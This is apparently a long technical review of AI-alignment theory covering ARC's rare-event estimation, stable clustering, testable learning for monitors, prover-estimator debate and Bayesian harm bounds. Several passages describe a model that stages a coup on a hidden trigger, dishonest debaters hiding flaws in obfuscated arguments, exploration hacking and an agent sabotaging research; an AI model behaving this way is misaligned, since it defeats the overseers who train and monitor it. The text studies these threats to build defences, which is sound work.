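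According to Matolcsi, ARC replied that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, the explanation should include that; otherwise the correlation doesn't matter. Matolcsi found this reasonable, but pointed out that a model has probably learned nothing about how often odd prompts will make it misbehave, so the estimate would not help developers predict accidental misbehaviour. A scheming model may have some idea of how likely it is to get its opportunity. Matolcsi regards extracting that belief as the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and doesn't see how ARC's methods for estimating low probabilities would help with it. Matolcsi also spent a year at ARC without working out what the phrase "what the model knows" means.

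*A Mike's-Eye View* argues that training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world's data to do so, unless someone has poisoned it. Researchers can therefore learn about the inputs from samples and reserve mechanistic analysis for the model. For example, if they know that an input follows a bell curve with an unknown mean, they can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output over that curve. This makes better use of the samples than running each one through the model. For prompts, researchers would still need a description of how people write that is good enough to capture combinations that almost never appear in the data. ARC says it has spent very little time on this problem.

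Matolcsi's second objection uses an example from Christiano. An AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is too large for current methods to factor, and then attempts a coup. Any input distribution that developers can sample from gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimator would give an estimate of almost no risk, and training to reduce such a small estimate would hardly change the model. ARC acknowledges the problem, and *Competing with sampling* suggests allowing distributions that nobody can sample from, such as one defined as the prime factors of RSA-2048. A mechanistic estimator might be able to reason from that definition without samples. Someone would still have to think of that distribution, or design an attacker that could find it, and Matolcsi doubts that finding such distributions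 is feasible.

Matolcsi also worried about which facts an explanation can leave unexplained. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no analysis of its weights will find a deeper reason. If explanations can include facts like that without justification, they might also include "the model behaves well in tests", which would make them useless. ARC has since changed its position and now wants to explain everything that happens inside a computation, accepting unexplained facts only about the data. It also prefers those facts to be simple, which counts against "this model always behaves well" because that statement is about as complicated as the model itself.

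The most basic objection is that the whole approach may not work. Matolcsi asks us to imagine giving ChatGPT ten random words from a dictionary and estimating the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi considers a reliable estimate impossible. When Matolcsi wrote this, ARC's only results on rare events were the method that performed worse than importance sampling and a theorem about a toy problem. The results on wide random networks are much better evidence that the approach can work for some networks, but they don't involve a trained model. ARC also studies very small trained networks, described in *AlgZoo* (2026). The largest one that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and they haven't yet managed to understand one with 432.

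## Can a favourable assumption be checked on the data at hand?

ARC's best results are for networks with random weights, a condition that trained networks don't meet. Many guarantees for ordinary algorithms also depend on favourable data. One example is clustering, which means sorting points into groups of similar ones. Most precise versions of it are NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast on every dataset. Yet people routinely cluster large datasets, for example to sort protein sequences into families.

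*Clustering is difficult only when it does not matter* (Daniely, Linial and Saks, 2012) gives one explanation in its title. Finding the best clustering may be easy when the points form clear groups and hard when they don't, but in the hard case nobody needs it.

### Clusters that survive errors in the data

Bilu and Linial (2009), in *Are stable instances easy?*, turned this idea into a definition. They call an instance γ-stable if its best solution remains the only best one after an adversary multiplies each weight by its own factor between 1 and γ. They studied how to split a network into two parts, and later researchers applied the definition to clustering, where the weights are the distances between points. Measured distances are often rough estimates, so a clustering that changes when they change slightly probably doesn't mean much.

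Suppose we want to split four points on a line, at 0, 1, 5 and 6, into two clusters. Each cluster is centred on one of its own points, and we want the smallest total distance from the points to their centres. The best clustering puts 0 with 1 and 5 with 6, for a total of 2. One of the next-best clusterings leaves 0 alone and groups 1, 5 and 6 around 5, for a total of 5. The adversary can make the two totals equal by stretching the distance between 0 and 1 from 1 to 4, so the instance is γ-stable for every γ below 4. If the points are at 0, 2, 5 and 7, the adversary only has to stretch the distance between 0 and 2 from 2 to 3, so that instance is γ-stable only for γ below 1.5.

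In *Metric Perturbation Resilience*, Makarychev and Makarychev (2016) gave an algorithm that provably finds the optimal clustering of every 2-stable instance (γ = 2) in polynomial time, for this measure of cost and several others. It first builds a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. It then finds the best way to split the tree into the right number of clusters by removing links. In the first example, the tree links 0 to 1, 1 to 5 and 5 to 6. Removing each link in turn gives three candidate clusterings, with costs of 5, 2 and 5. With 100 points and two clusters, there are 99 candidates, compared with about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to split the points.

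The proof begins by showing that, in a 2-stable instance, every point is more than twice as far from any other cluster's centre as from its own. Let u be a point at distance r from its own centre c, and let v be a point at distance s from u that belongs to another cluster, with centre c′. The distance from v to c is at most r + s, so v is less than (r + s)/2 from c′. Therefore

$$2r\ <\ d(u,c')\ \le\ s+d(v,c')\ <\ s+\frac{r+s}{2}$$

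which gives r < s. Every point is thus closer to its own centre than to any point in another cluster. The algorithm builds the tree by adding the shortest useful links first, so it connects each point to its centre without leaving the cluster, and the optimal clustering must be one of the candidates. For one of the cost measures, no fast algorithm can handle every instance with a stability even slightly below 2, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

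### Does real data meet the condition?

Stability is a property of the optimal clustering, which users don't have. *Clustering is Easy When ... What?* (Ben-David, 2015) argues that a useful condition should hold for most of the data people want to cluster, make the problem easy, and come with a fast test of whether it holds. None of the conditions the paper surveys has such a test, because all of them refer to the optimal clustering. The paper also finds the values these conditions require unrealistic. For example, one condition gives fast algorithms for large numbers of clusters only if the centres are at least 200 times as far apart as the average point is from its centre.

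Adding random noise to inputs helped explain why the simplex method is fast in practice, but it doesn't help justify the assumption that an instance is stable. Bilu and Linial point out that a random instance is almost never stable, and argue that the rare stable instances include all the realistic ones. Roughgarden calls this a plausible narrative about real data, which is weaker support than a check on the data itself.

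Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Block Stability for MAP Inference*, examined real instances from computer vision, including the problem of estimating the depth of each pixel from two photographs taken side by side. They report that such instances rarely, if ever, satisfy the full condition assumed by the original theorem. But in one example more than 95% of the solution stayed the same after a perturbation, and the instances contained large stable blocks. They also proved that a standard fast method gives the right answer on any block that is stable and has some extra margin at its edges, which helps explain why the method works so well on these instances in practice.

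### Answers that come with a certificate

An algorithm designed for stable instances can return a poor answer on an unstable one without warning. Makarychev, Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan (2013), in *Bilu–Linial Stable Instances of Max Cut and Minimum Multiway Cut*, noticed this weakness in earlier work and designed algorithms that either find an optimal solution or prove that the instance isn't γ-stable. Researchers call such algorithms robust, and people can use them without knowing beforehand whether their data are stable.

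Angelidakis, Awasthi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilu-Linial Stability, Certified Algorithms and the Independent Set Problem*, suggest an application that shows how this can work. A program reads news articles and extracts statements about who won which Olympic medal, each with a confidence score. Some statements contradict each other, and the program must find the consistent set with the highest total score. Finding that set is NP-hard. If the program may accept fractions of statements, as long as the fractions for any two contradictory statements add up to at most 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which is easy to solve.

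Suppose three statements name different winners of the same medal. With scores of 3, 1 and 1, the linear program fully accepts the first statement, for a total of 3. It could also have chosen any consistent set, so no such set scores higher and this answer must be optimal. With scores of 1.5, 1 and 1, the linear program accepts half of each statement, for a total of 1.75. That answer isn't usable, but it proves that the instance isn't 2-stable, because Angelidakis and colleagues show that the linear program never gives fractional solutions on 2-stable instances of this kind. Here, doubling the second score would indeed make the second statement the best choice instead of the first.

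Robust algorithms give certainty, but they may need more stable instances. If each statement contradicts at most Δ others, the robust algorithm of Angelidakis and colleagues requires a stability of Δ − 1. Another of their algorithms requires only about Δ/√(log Δ), but it can fail without any warning.

For every instance, a γ-certified algorithm returns a usable answer and a changed set of weights, each between 1 and γ times the original, for which that answer is optimal. Suppose one statement has a score of 5 and contradicts three others, which have scores of 4 each and are consistent with each other. A greedy program accepts the highest-scoring statement first, so its total is 5 instead of 12. Its answer would be optimal if that statement's score were 12, which is 2.4 times as high. Users can then look for more evidence about that statement. Angelidakis and colleagues prove that the greedy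 method never needs a factor above Δ, which is 3 in this example.

### Testing the data before trusting the learner

Learning algorithms often depend on an assumption about how examples are distributed. A halfspace, for example, is a rule that answers yes on one side of a flat boundary and no on the other. If some labels are wrong, there may be no halfspace that fits them all, and the aim is to find a rule whose error is within ε of the best halfspace's. When the data follow a bell curve in n dimensions, this takes time polynomial in n for any fixed ε. Without an assumption about the data, all known algorithms take exponential time.

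Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, pair the learner with a test of the data. Their approach, called testable learning, has two requirements:

- Whatever the distribution, it is unlikely that the test accepts and the learner misses its error bound.
- If the distributional assumption holds, the test probably accepts.

The second requirement rules out a test that rejects everything. The first lets the test accept data that violate the assumption, as long as the learner still does well. The test needs this leeway because no finite sample can establish that data follow a bell curve. Even for 100 yes-or-no features, checking that all combinations are equally likely takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ examples, or about 10¹⁵.

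Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's test compares simple averages of the data with their values for a bell curve. For example, if each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, its fourth power should average 3, and the product of two different coordinates should average 0. When all such averages up to a certain degree are close to the bell curve's values, the data can't be too spread out or too bunched up in any direction. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that a low-degree polynomial can then approximate any halfspace, and the learner fits such a polynomial to the labels.

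Measuring the learner's error on fresh examples can't replace the test, because the error rate can be the same whether the test should accept or reject. Suppose the learner's rule is wrong 25% of the time. If a nearly perfect halfspace exists and the learner missed it because the data were unsuitable, the test should reject. If the data are fine and no halfspace errs less than 24% of the time, the test should accept.

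For halfspaces, later work made learning with a test about as fast as learning without one, but both take time of roughly n to the power 1/ε². For ε = 0.1 the exponent is about 100, so the result mostly shows what is possible in principle. For some other rules, learning with a test takes far longer. Monotone rules, where changing a feature from no to yes never changes the answer from yes to no, can be learned in time of roughly 2^√n without a test, but any method with a test needs time exponential in n. For n = 100, ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 steps without a test and 10³⁰ with one.

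The same exponential bound applies to convex regions, which have no dents or holes. To prove it, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan draw an enormous list of points from a bell curve and take the data only from that list. A test that uses a small part of the list can't distinguish this data from fresh draws from the bell curve. In high dimensions, hardly any of the points lies between the others, so for almost any selection of them, some convex region contains those points and no others on the list. If the selection is random, the learner can only guess the labels of points it hasn't been given, even though a convex region labels every point correctly.

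The original definition also lets a test reject data that deviate only slightly from the assumption. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) describes newer versions that tolerate small deviations. According to *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026), researchers have extended the approach to assumptions about label noise and to a few problems outside learning.

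### When deployment data have no labels

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) adapts the idea to systems that receive new kinds of input after training. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from deployment. It either rejects the deployment data or returns a rule whose error on that data is, with high probability, at most ε. It must usually accept the data if the training and deployment distributions are the same. The deployment inputs can have any distribution, but the training inputs must follow a known one, such as a bell curve. In the basic version, the same true rule determines the labels in training and deployment.

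The monitor described earlier, which learns a threshold for harmful requests, shows how this is possible. Suppose the training examples show that the threshold lies between 0.49 and 0.51, so the correct label for any score outside that interval is known. If only 40 of 10,000 deployment requests score inside it, the monitor's error is at most about 0.4%, with some allowance for sampling, and the learner accepts. If 3,000 do, it rejects. It would also accept if nearly all deployment requests scored above 0.9 and hardly any training examples did, even though the density-ratio bound for safety tests would then be nearly useless.

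This method fails if the training examples all have the same label. If none is harmful, they contain almost no information about where the harmful region lies. For halfspaces and bell-curve training data, Klivans and colleagues instead check that simple averages of the deployment data match those of a bell curve. If they do, few deployment inputs can lie far out in any direction, so few can fall in the harmful region, wherever it is. The learner can therefore bound how often a failure will occur without having seen one.

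When no single rule fits both sets of labels, the error bound grows in proportion to λ, the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any one rule can achieve. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this. If the right answer to a request changes between training and deployment, the unlabelled requests stay the same, so a learner can't detect the change from them.

The amount of data required depends heavily on whether the labels are clean. A linear probe, which monitors an AI model by checking whether a weighted sum of its internal activations crosses a threshold, is a halfspace. For a halfspace through the origin in 1,000 dimensions, with ε = 1% and a 5% chance that the procedure fails, the theorem for noisy labels needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ unlabelled examples, up to a constant factor. If some halfspace fits every label, another method needs about 840,000, also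 up to a constant factor. Real activations may not follow any of the distributions that these theorems assume.

Dropping the assumption about the training data makes the problem much harder. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an efficient learner for halfspaces would then also solve a learning problem that has been open for decades. The paper also proves that rejecting a whole deployment set is no easier than declining individual cases. A learner that rejects a set has detected some difference between training and deployment data, and repeating this on smaller and smaller regions isolates the unfamiliar cases. For halfspaces, the difficulty disappears if, before deployment, the learner can get labels for inputs it chooses. AI developers can often do this, since they can write prompts and have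 people label them.

### Limiting the loss when advice is wrong

Some assumptions are forecasts, which nobody can check until it is too late to use them. Researchers who study algorithms with predictions limit the damage a wrong forecast can do. In their standard example, the rent-or-buy problem, renting skis costs $1 a day and buying them costs $100, but the skier doesn't know how long the season will last. With perfect foresight, the skier would buy immediately if the season had at least 100 days and otherwise rent throughout. Without a forecast, a good rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. The skier then pays at most $199 when the lowest possible cost is $100, and never pays more than 1.99 times the lowest possible cost.

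Suppose a forecast predicts whether the season will last at least 100 days. In 2018, Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar proposed a rule with a setting λ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the λ above). The skier buys on day 100λ if the forecast is for a long season and on day 100/λ if it is for a short one. The skier pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times if it is wrong. With λ = 0.5, a skier whose forecast is for a long season buys on day 50 and pays $149. That is 1.49 times the lowest possible cost if the season is long, but 2.98 times if it ends that day.

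| Rule | Highest cost ratio if the forecast is right | Highest cost ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the forecast | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.49 | 2.99 |
| λ = 0.1 | 1.09 | 10.99 |
| Follow the forecast completely | 1 | Unlimited |

The skier only needs to know how large a loss would be acceptable, not how reliable the forecast is. Developers could treat advice from an untrusted AI similarly, as long as they can switch to another plan before the damage grows.

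### Alignment assumptions that have no test

Many alignment guarantees say that harm is limited if some assumption holds. Developers who are 90% sure of the assumption must then accept up to a 10% chance that the guarantee doesn't apply. A test like Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's would replace that judgement with

$$P(\text{the test accepts and the harm rate exceeds } \varepsilon)\ \le\ \delta$$

Developers who deploy only after the test accepts have at most a δ chance of deploying a system whose harm exceeds ε, however unlikely the assumption was. If the assumption is false, the product is usually delayed. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan don't discuss alignment, and the comparison is limited because the adversary in testable learning chooses a distribution but can't react to the test, whereas a capable model might react to it.

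Nobody has such a test for several assumptions that alignment arguments rely on. Some proofs about how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves assume that training has reached an equilibrium. AISI's learning theory agenda includes the question of whether researchers can detect that a model has reached even a local optimum. It also includes finding a limit on how quickly a model loses its safety training when developers train it further. Other examples are the strategy-stealing assumption and the requirement in some debate proofs that arguments be stable.

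The assumption that a model has no hidden goals is especially hard to test. Honest and deceptive models can both behave well in an evaluation, just as a 25% error rate can occur on both suitable and unsuitable data. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan avoided that ambiguity by measuring something other than the error rate. AISI proposes looking for a measurable statistic that correlates with hidden goals in models trained by reinforcement learning. A correlation would be useful evidence, but a guarantee would require that models with hidden goals almost never pass a test based on the statistic, even if they are unlike any models researchers have studied.

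## Can AI debate be guaranteed correct when arguments are stable?

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a person judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. Some proofs that debate leads to correct answers assume stability, as the clustering algorithms do. In debate, an argument is stable if small errors in its supporting claims don't change its conclusion.

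The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of an AI programmer that submits a large change to some software. A second AI, the critic, claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The programmer traces the function step by step, the critic disputes a step that calls a library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the software runs on a different version of the library, so the judge now only has to look up which version the software uses.

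Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with little time can settle extremely hard problems through debate if both debaters have unlimited computing power, because the critic can then always find the faulty step. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit this.

### Hiding a flaw in a long argument

Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048, which nobody can factor, has any prime factors. Both debaters can run a quick test which shows that it does. A dishonest debater argues that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify the false claim could factor the number. If the honest debater guesses each time the dishonest one splits the disputed range, the judge almost always ends up checking a small range that contains no factor. An argument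 like this, which both debaters know is flawed but in which neither can find the flaw, is called an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* how the problem arose when people debated physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. They had already changed the rules to stop debaters from being evasive or ambiguous. But a dishonest debater could still choose a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. After many such steps, the debater had either reached a true claim or collected enough false ones to defend almost anything. Barnes and Christiano thought this was possible for every physics question they had studied.

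The judge couldn't just reject long arguments, because honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments already had about 30 claims each when less than half of their structure was filled in, and an error in any of many claims could have undermined the conclusion. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may only be able to trust an argument if random checking would expose its flaws, either because it is short or because it stays correct unless many steps are wrong.

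### Replacing the search for a flaw with probabilities

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, one debater, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is. Code reviewers do something similar when they can't find the bug in a tangled function but still doubt that it works and ask for tests.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
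2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining them, such as a majority vote.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns the results into a verdict of 1 or 0 on the claim. If the prover said "too low", it earns the verdict minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the reverse. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns.
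5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, a person judges the claim directly. Each round has higher stakes than the one before.

In the RSA-2048 example, the prover might split the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges and claim that each is empty. The estimator can't locate the factor, so it assigns each claim a 1% chance of being false and treats exactly one as false. That agrees with its first answer, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison. If the prover then picks a range and claims that the 99% probability of its being empty is too low, it gains one point in the 99 cases where the range is empty and loses 99 points in the remaining case. The prover's average gain is zero, even though the estimator hasn't found the factor.

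### When is an argument stable?

A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a correct argument. Suppose some code works, and the prover argues that it works because each of its 100 parts does. The estimator says that the code has only a 20% chance of working. To justify this, it gives each part a 0.8% chance of being the only faulty one, which adds up to an 80% chance of a fault. Whichever part the prover picks, the estimator's probability for that part is off by only 0.8 percentage points, so an honest prover gains almost nothing.

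Now suppose the prover offers five independent tests, and both sides agree that the code works if at least three pass. To claim that the code fails 80% of the time, the estimator needs at least three tests to fail in 80% of the draws. That is an average of at least 2.4 failures, so at least one test must fail with probability at least 48%. The prover picks that test, the judge sees it pass, and the estimator loses 60 times as much as with the 100 parts.

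The 2025 definition makes this precise. Let pᵢ be the correct probability of subclaim i, given the earlier subclaims, and let qᵢ be some other estimate of it. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if

$$|p_i-q_i|<\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i\quad\Rightarrow\quad \big|P_p(\text{claim accepted})-P_q(\text{claim accepted})\big|<\rho\,\varepsilon$$

The original theorem set ρ to 1/2, so the error in a claim had to be at most half the error in its subclaims. With ε = 0.1, the claim's error can be at most 5%. If each of the five tests has an independent 10% chance of a wrong result, the majority is wrong less than 0.9% of the time. A rule that all five must pass would be wrong 41% of the time.

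This definition doesn't cover an estimator whose errors coincide, for example one that gives all five tests a 10% chance of failing together. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem and uses a different definition. An argument is now ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the overall probabilities of the subclaims change the claim's probability by at most ρε, even if the errors coincide. The smallest possible ρ for any argument is now 1. The majority of five tests has a ρ of 5/3, and the 100 parts that must all work have a ρ of 100.

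### Two unequal guarantees

Suppose the argument has d levels of subclaims. In the revised version, an honest prover that has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim has an expected payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

against any estimator, however much computing power it has. If the estimator lies at the start, then it must either keep lying until a person catches it or switch to honest probabilities and pay for the inconsistency. Because the stakes rise each round, that payment outweighs anything it gained earlier.

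The guarantee against dishonesty doesn't require stability. For any prover that answers a share a of questions correctly, some estimator holds its average payoff to at most

$$\frac{a}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where η can be as small as we like if the estimator is large enough. A prover that is always wrong therefore earns almost nothing, even if its arguments are unstable and nobody can find their flaws.

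A correct answer that has no stable argument may also earn almost nothing, so the method errs towards rejection. If the estimator is playing well and the prover earns 95% of what an honest prover could, at least about 95% of its answers are correct. A low payoff may mean that the prover is lying or that it has no stable argument for the truth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their result as average-case, but it meets an intermediate standard because it holds for every strategy the prover might choose, including deliberate obfuscation, and only the questions come from a fixed distribution. A prover that lies about one question in 10,000 loses only about one ten-thousandth of its payoff, so the theorem does little to prevent rare lies. The theorem also guarantees an estimator that defeats any given prover, but that estimator can depend on the prover, so a single estimator may not defeat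 them all.

### What the estimator needs

According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's. This is true in the sense that the cost grows only polynomially with the length of the question, but the other factors can be enormous. The proof starts with an estimator that considers every combination of answers equally likely. It looks for a way in which the prover's own moves could reveal a difference between these probabilities and the truth, corrects the probabilities, and repeats this until no large difference remains. For q subclaims and a remaining difference of δ, the number of corrections is of order

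$$\frac{4^{q}}{\delta^2}$$

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096, and δ must be smaller than that to be useful. With ten subclaims per claim, the formula then gives more than 10 trillion corrections. With 99 subclaims, 4^q alone is more than 10⁵⁹. A claim becomes more stable when it rests on more evidence, but the number of corrections the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of pieces of evidence.

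Each correction also requires the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator of bounded size exists, but nobody can run the procedure that constructs it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one as good.

### Does this solve the original problem?

Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for the AI Alignment Forum, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since it was already clear that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

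Irving agreed. He wanted more experiments with human participants and more datasets that test for obfuscation, because most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, a colleague at AISI, thought the result should matter to most people who knew about obfuscation. He asked whether Barnes's concern was that the estimator might be impractical. Barnes replied that the protocol didn't solve the examples in the original post.

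Barnes also noted that the stability condition excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. Under the 2025 definition, even a claim that rests on a single subclaim is never stable, because the error passes through at full size instead of shrinking by half. The revised definition allows such arguments, but debate saves no work on them. If we split a million-step proof in half 20 times, ρ is 2 at each level and 2²⁰ is about a million, which makes the payoff so small that the judge might as well check every step.

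Barnes saw two ways forward. Obfuscation may be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find stable arguments for what they know. Alternatively, a better protocol might detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to know where any flaw would be. People could then trust some long, delicate arguments that the current protocol rejects.

### Random checks, and why black-box debate can't beat them

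*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with a much simpler procedure. The first debater, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second, Bob, calculates ρ for this argument. Alice loses if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last claim.

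Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error, so ρ is 4. If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, Bob might have to check all 50 to find an error, and her argument loses under the rules because a single error could change the result.

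Over d levels, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,100 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every final claim would take 99⁵ judgements, or about 9.5 billion. Bob never needs to know where the error is. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

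Li and colleagues prove that this is instance optimal. If ρ is the lowest sensitivity possible at each step of the argument for a particular question, no protocol can reliably settle that question with fewer than about ρᵈ human judgements. The proof assumes that the final claims are all different and that debaters can only learn what a person would say by asking them. Under these conditions, the result confirms Barnes and Christiano's suspicion that only short or robust arguments are trustworthy. A better protocol would have to use something more, such as knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

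### Evidence that only looks independent

A majority vote makes an argument stable, but the vote also has to give the right answer. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a fragile argument can be made stable if there is enough independent evidence for every human judgement it needs. They warned that when debaters use this method, safety depends on the evidence being independent. The protocol can't check this. The revision leaves the theorem out, but the agreed rule for combining subclaims raises the same problem. If all 99 papers use the same faulty dataset, a majority can support a false assumption even though every debater reports the papers accurately. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, but hidden dependence can lead it to accept a false answer.

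*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* works out how much damage correlated errors can do. It is a forum post by a 14-year-old independent researcher who asked specialists to check it. Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that most of 99 pieces are wrong is negligible. If all the errors come from one shared blind spot, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, however many pieces there are. Checks on individual pieces would find the same 1% error rate in both cases. Even with a correlation of only 0.01 between errors, any amount of evidence is worth no more than 100 independent pieces.

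The post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and rejecting a vote if the possible error is too large. This would help against accidental dependence, but a patient adversary could build up a good record first. The calculations are standard probability and show why the number of sources is a poor measure of a vote's safety.

### Debate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might try to sabotage that research. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case this way, but they show where a debate theorem would fit.

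| Premise | Evidence in the sketch | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters of realistic size can play well, and playing well means being honest | A theorem such as the one for prover-estimator debate | Evidence that real questions have stable arguments |
| Training has taught the system to play well | Further training brings little improvement | A way to show that the system isn't avoiding better strategies |
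| The judges are accurate | Trial debates with known answers | A limit on systematic errors, especially where nobody knows the answer |
| The system stays honest in use | Training continues during deployment | Proof that retraining is fast enough |
| A few errors can't cause a disaster | Restrictions on what the system can do | Confidence that the restrictions hold |

The theorem mainly supports the first premise. For the second, developers would need to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues suggest several approaches, such as training one debater further while the other stays fixed, to see whether the first debater had missed better strategies. They don't know how to get a robust guarantee.

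The first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate didn't get far enough to test this guarantee. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long reading passages. They trained the estimator directly on answers from a stronger model, which should have made its task easier. But the smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the provers' average rewards were mostly near zero or negative, and subclaims drifted from the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way training works, but with such small models and short debates, it is hard to tell this apart from a lack of ability. They don't consider the result a refutation of the theory, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

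Training with simpler forms of debate looks more promising. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this training made a strong model less likely to exploit the mistakes of a weaker AI judge. But debate may help for reasons unrelated to these theorems. In tests on code and logic, *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and leaving out later rebuttals made almost no difference. The paper notes that rebuttals might still matter in training.

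The premise about judges is harder to satisfy if AI models stand in for people, as the sketch assumes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with people (507 in total) and more than 40 with language models. Debate helped the people correct their judgements. Its effects on the weaker models ranged from significant improvements to lower accuracy, and in most settings the models gained much less than the people did. A theorem that treats the judge's answers as the truth can't correct for the judge's mistakes.

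The last premise is a version of Christiano's low-stakes condition. The theorem limits the share of wrong answers but not which ones are wrong, so Buhl and colleagues assume the system might make its remaining errors where they do the most harm. They would keep the agent in an offline data centre, let it work for about 12 hours at a time, and reset everything afterwards. The agent would send back only a research paper, which would have to pass several separate debates before anyone used it.

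## Can a safety bound cover only the hypotheses that evidence leaves plausible?

Someone who deploys an AI agent has to decide whether an action is safe enough to take, but several theories of the world may fit the evidence and disagree about the risk. Christiano relies on judgement to decide which failure stories are plausible. In Bayesian statistics, we can instead measure a theory's plausibility by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observed data under that theory. We can call a theory plausible if its posterior is high enough, and bound the risk of an action by the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

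*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If they vote on whether an action is dangerous, the majority may outvote the member who is right. But the committee's highest estimate of the danger can't be lower than that member's estimate.

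### How the threshold decides the verdict

Suppose three theories remain, and they disagree about one proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

The products add up to the Bayesian average, which is about 0.05. If the plausible set contains every theory with at least a tenth of the top posterior, the cut-off is 0.07, so the set contains A and B and the bound on harm is 0.02. If we lower the threshold to a twentieth, the cut-off is 0.035, the set also includes C, and the bound rises to 0.9.

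A developer who accepts risks of up to 3% would approve the action with the first threshold and reject it with the second. The average would also lead to rejection, so the worst case over a plausible set can be less cautious than a plain average. This happens because C accounts for almost 90% of the average but has no effect on the maximum once it is outside the set. For any set S, the two are related by

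$$\text{average harm}\ \le\ \max_{i\in S}\,\mathrm{harm}_i\;+\;P(\text{theories outside } S)$$

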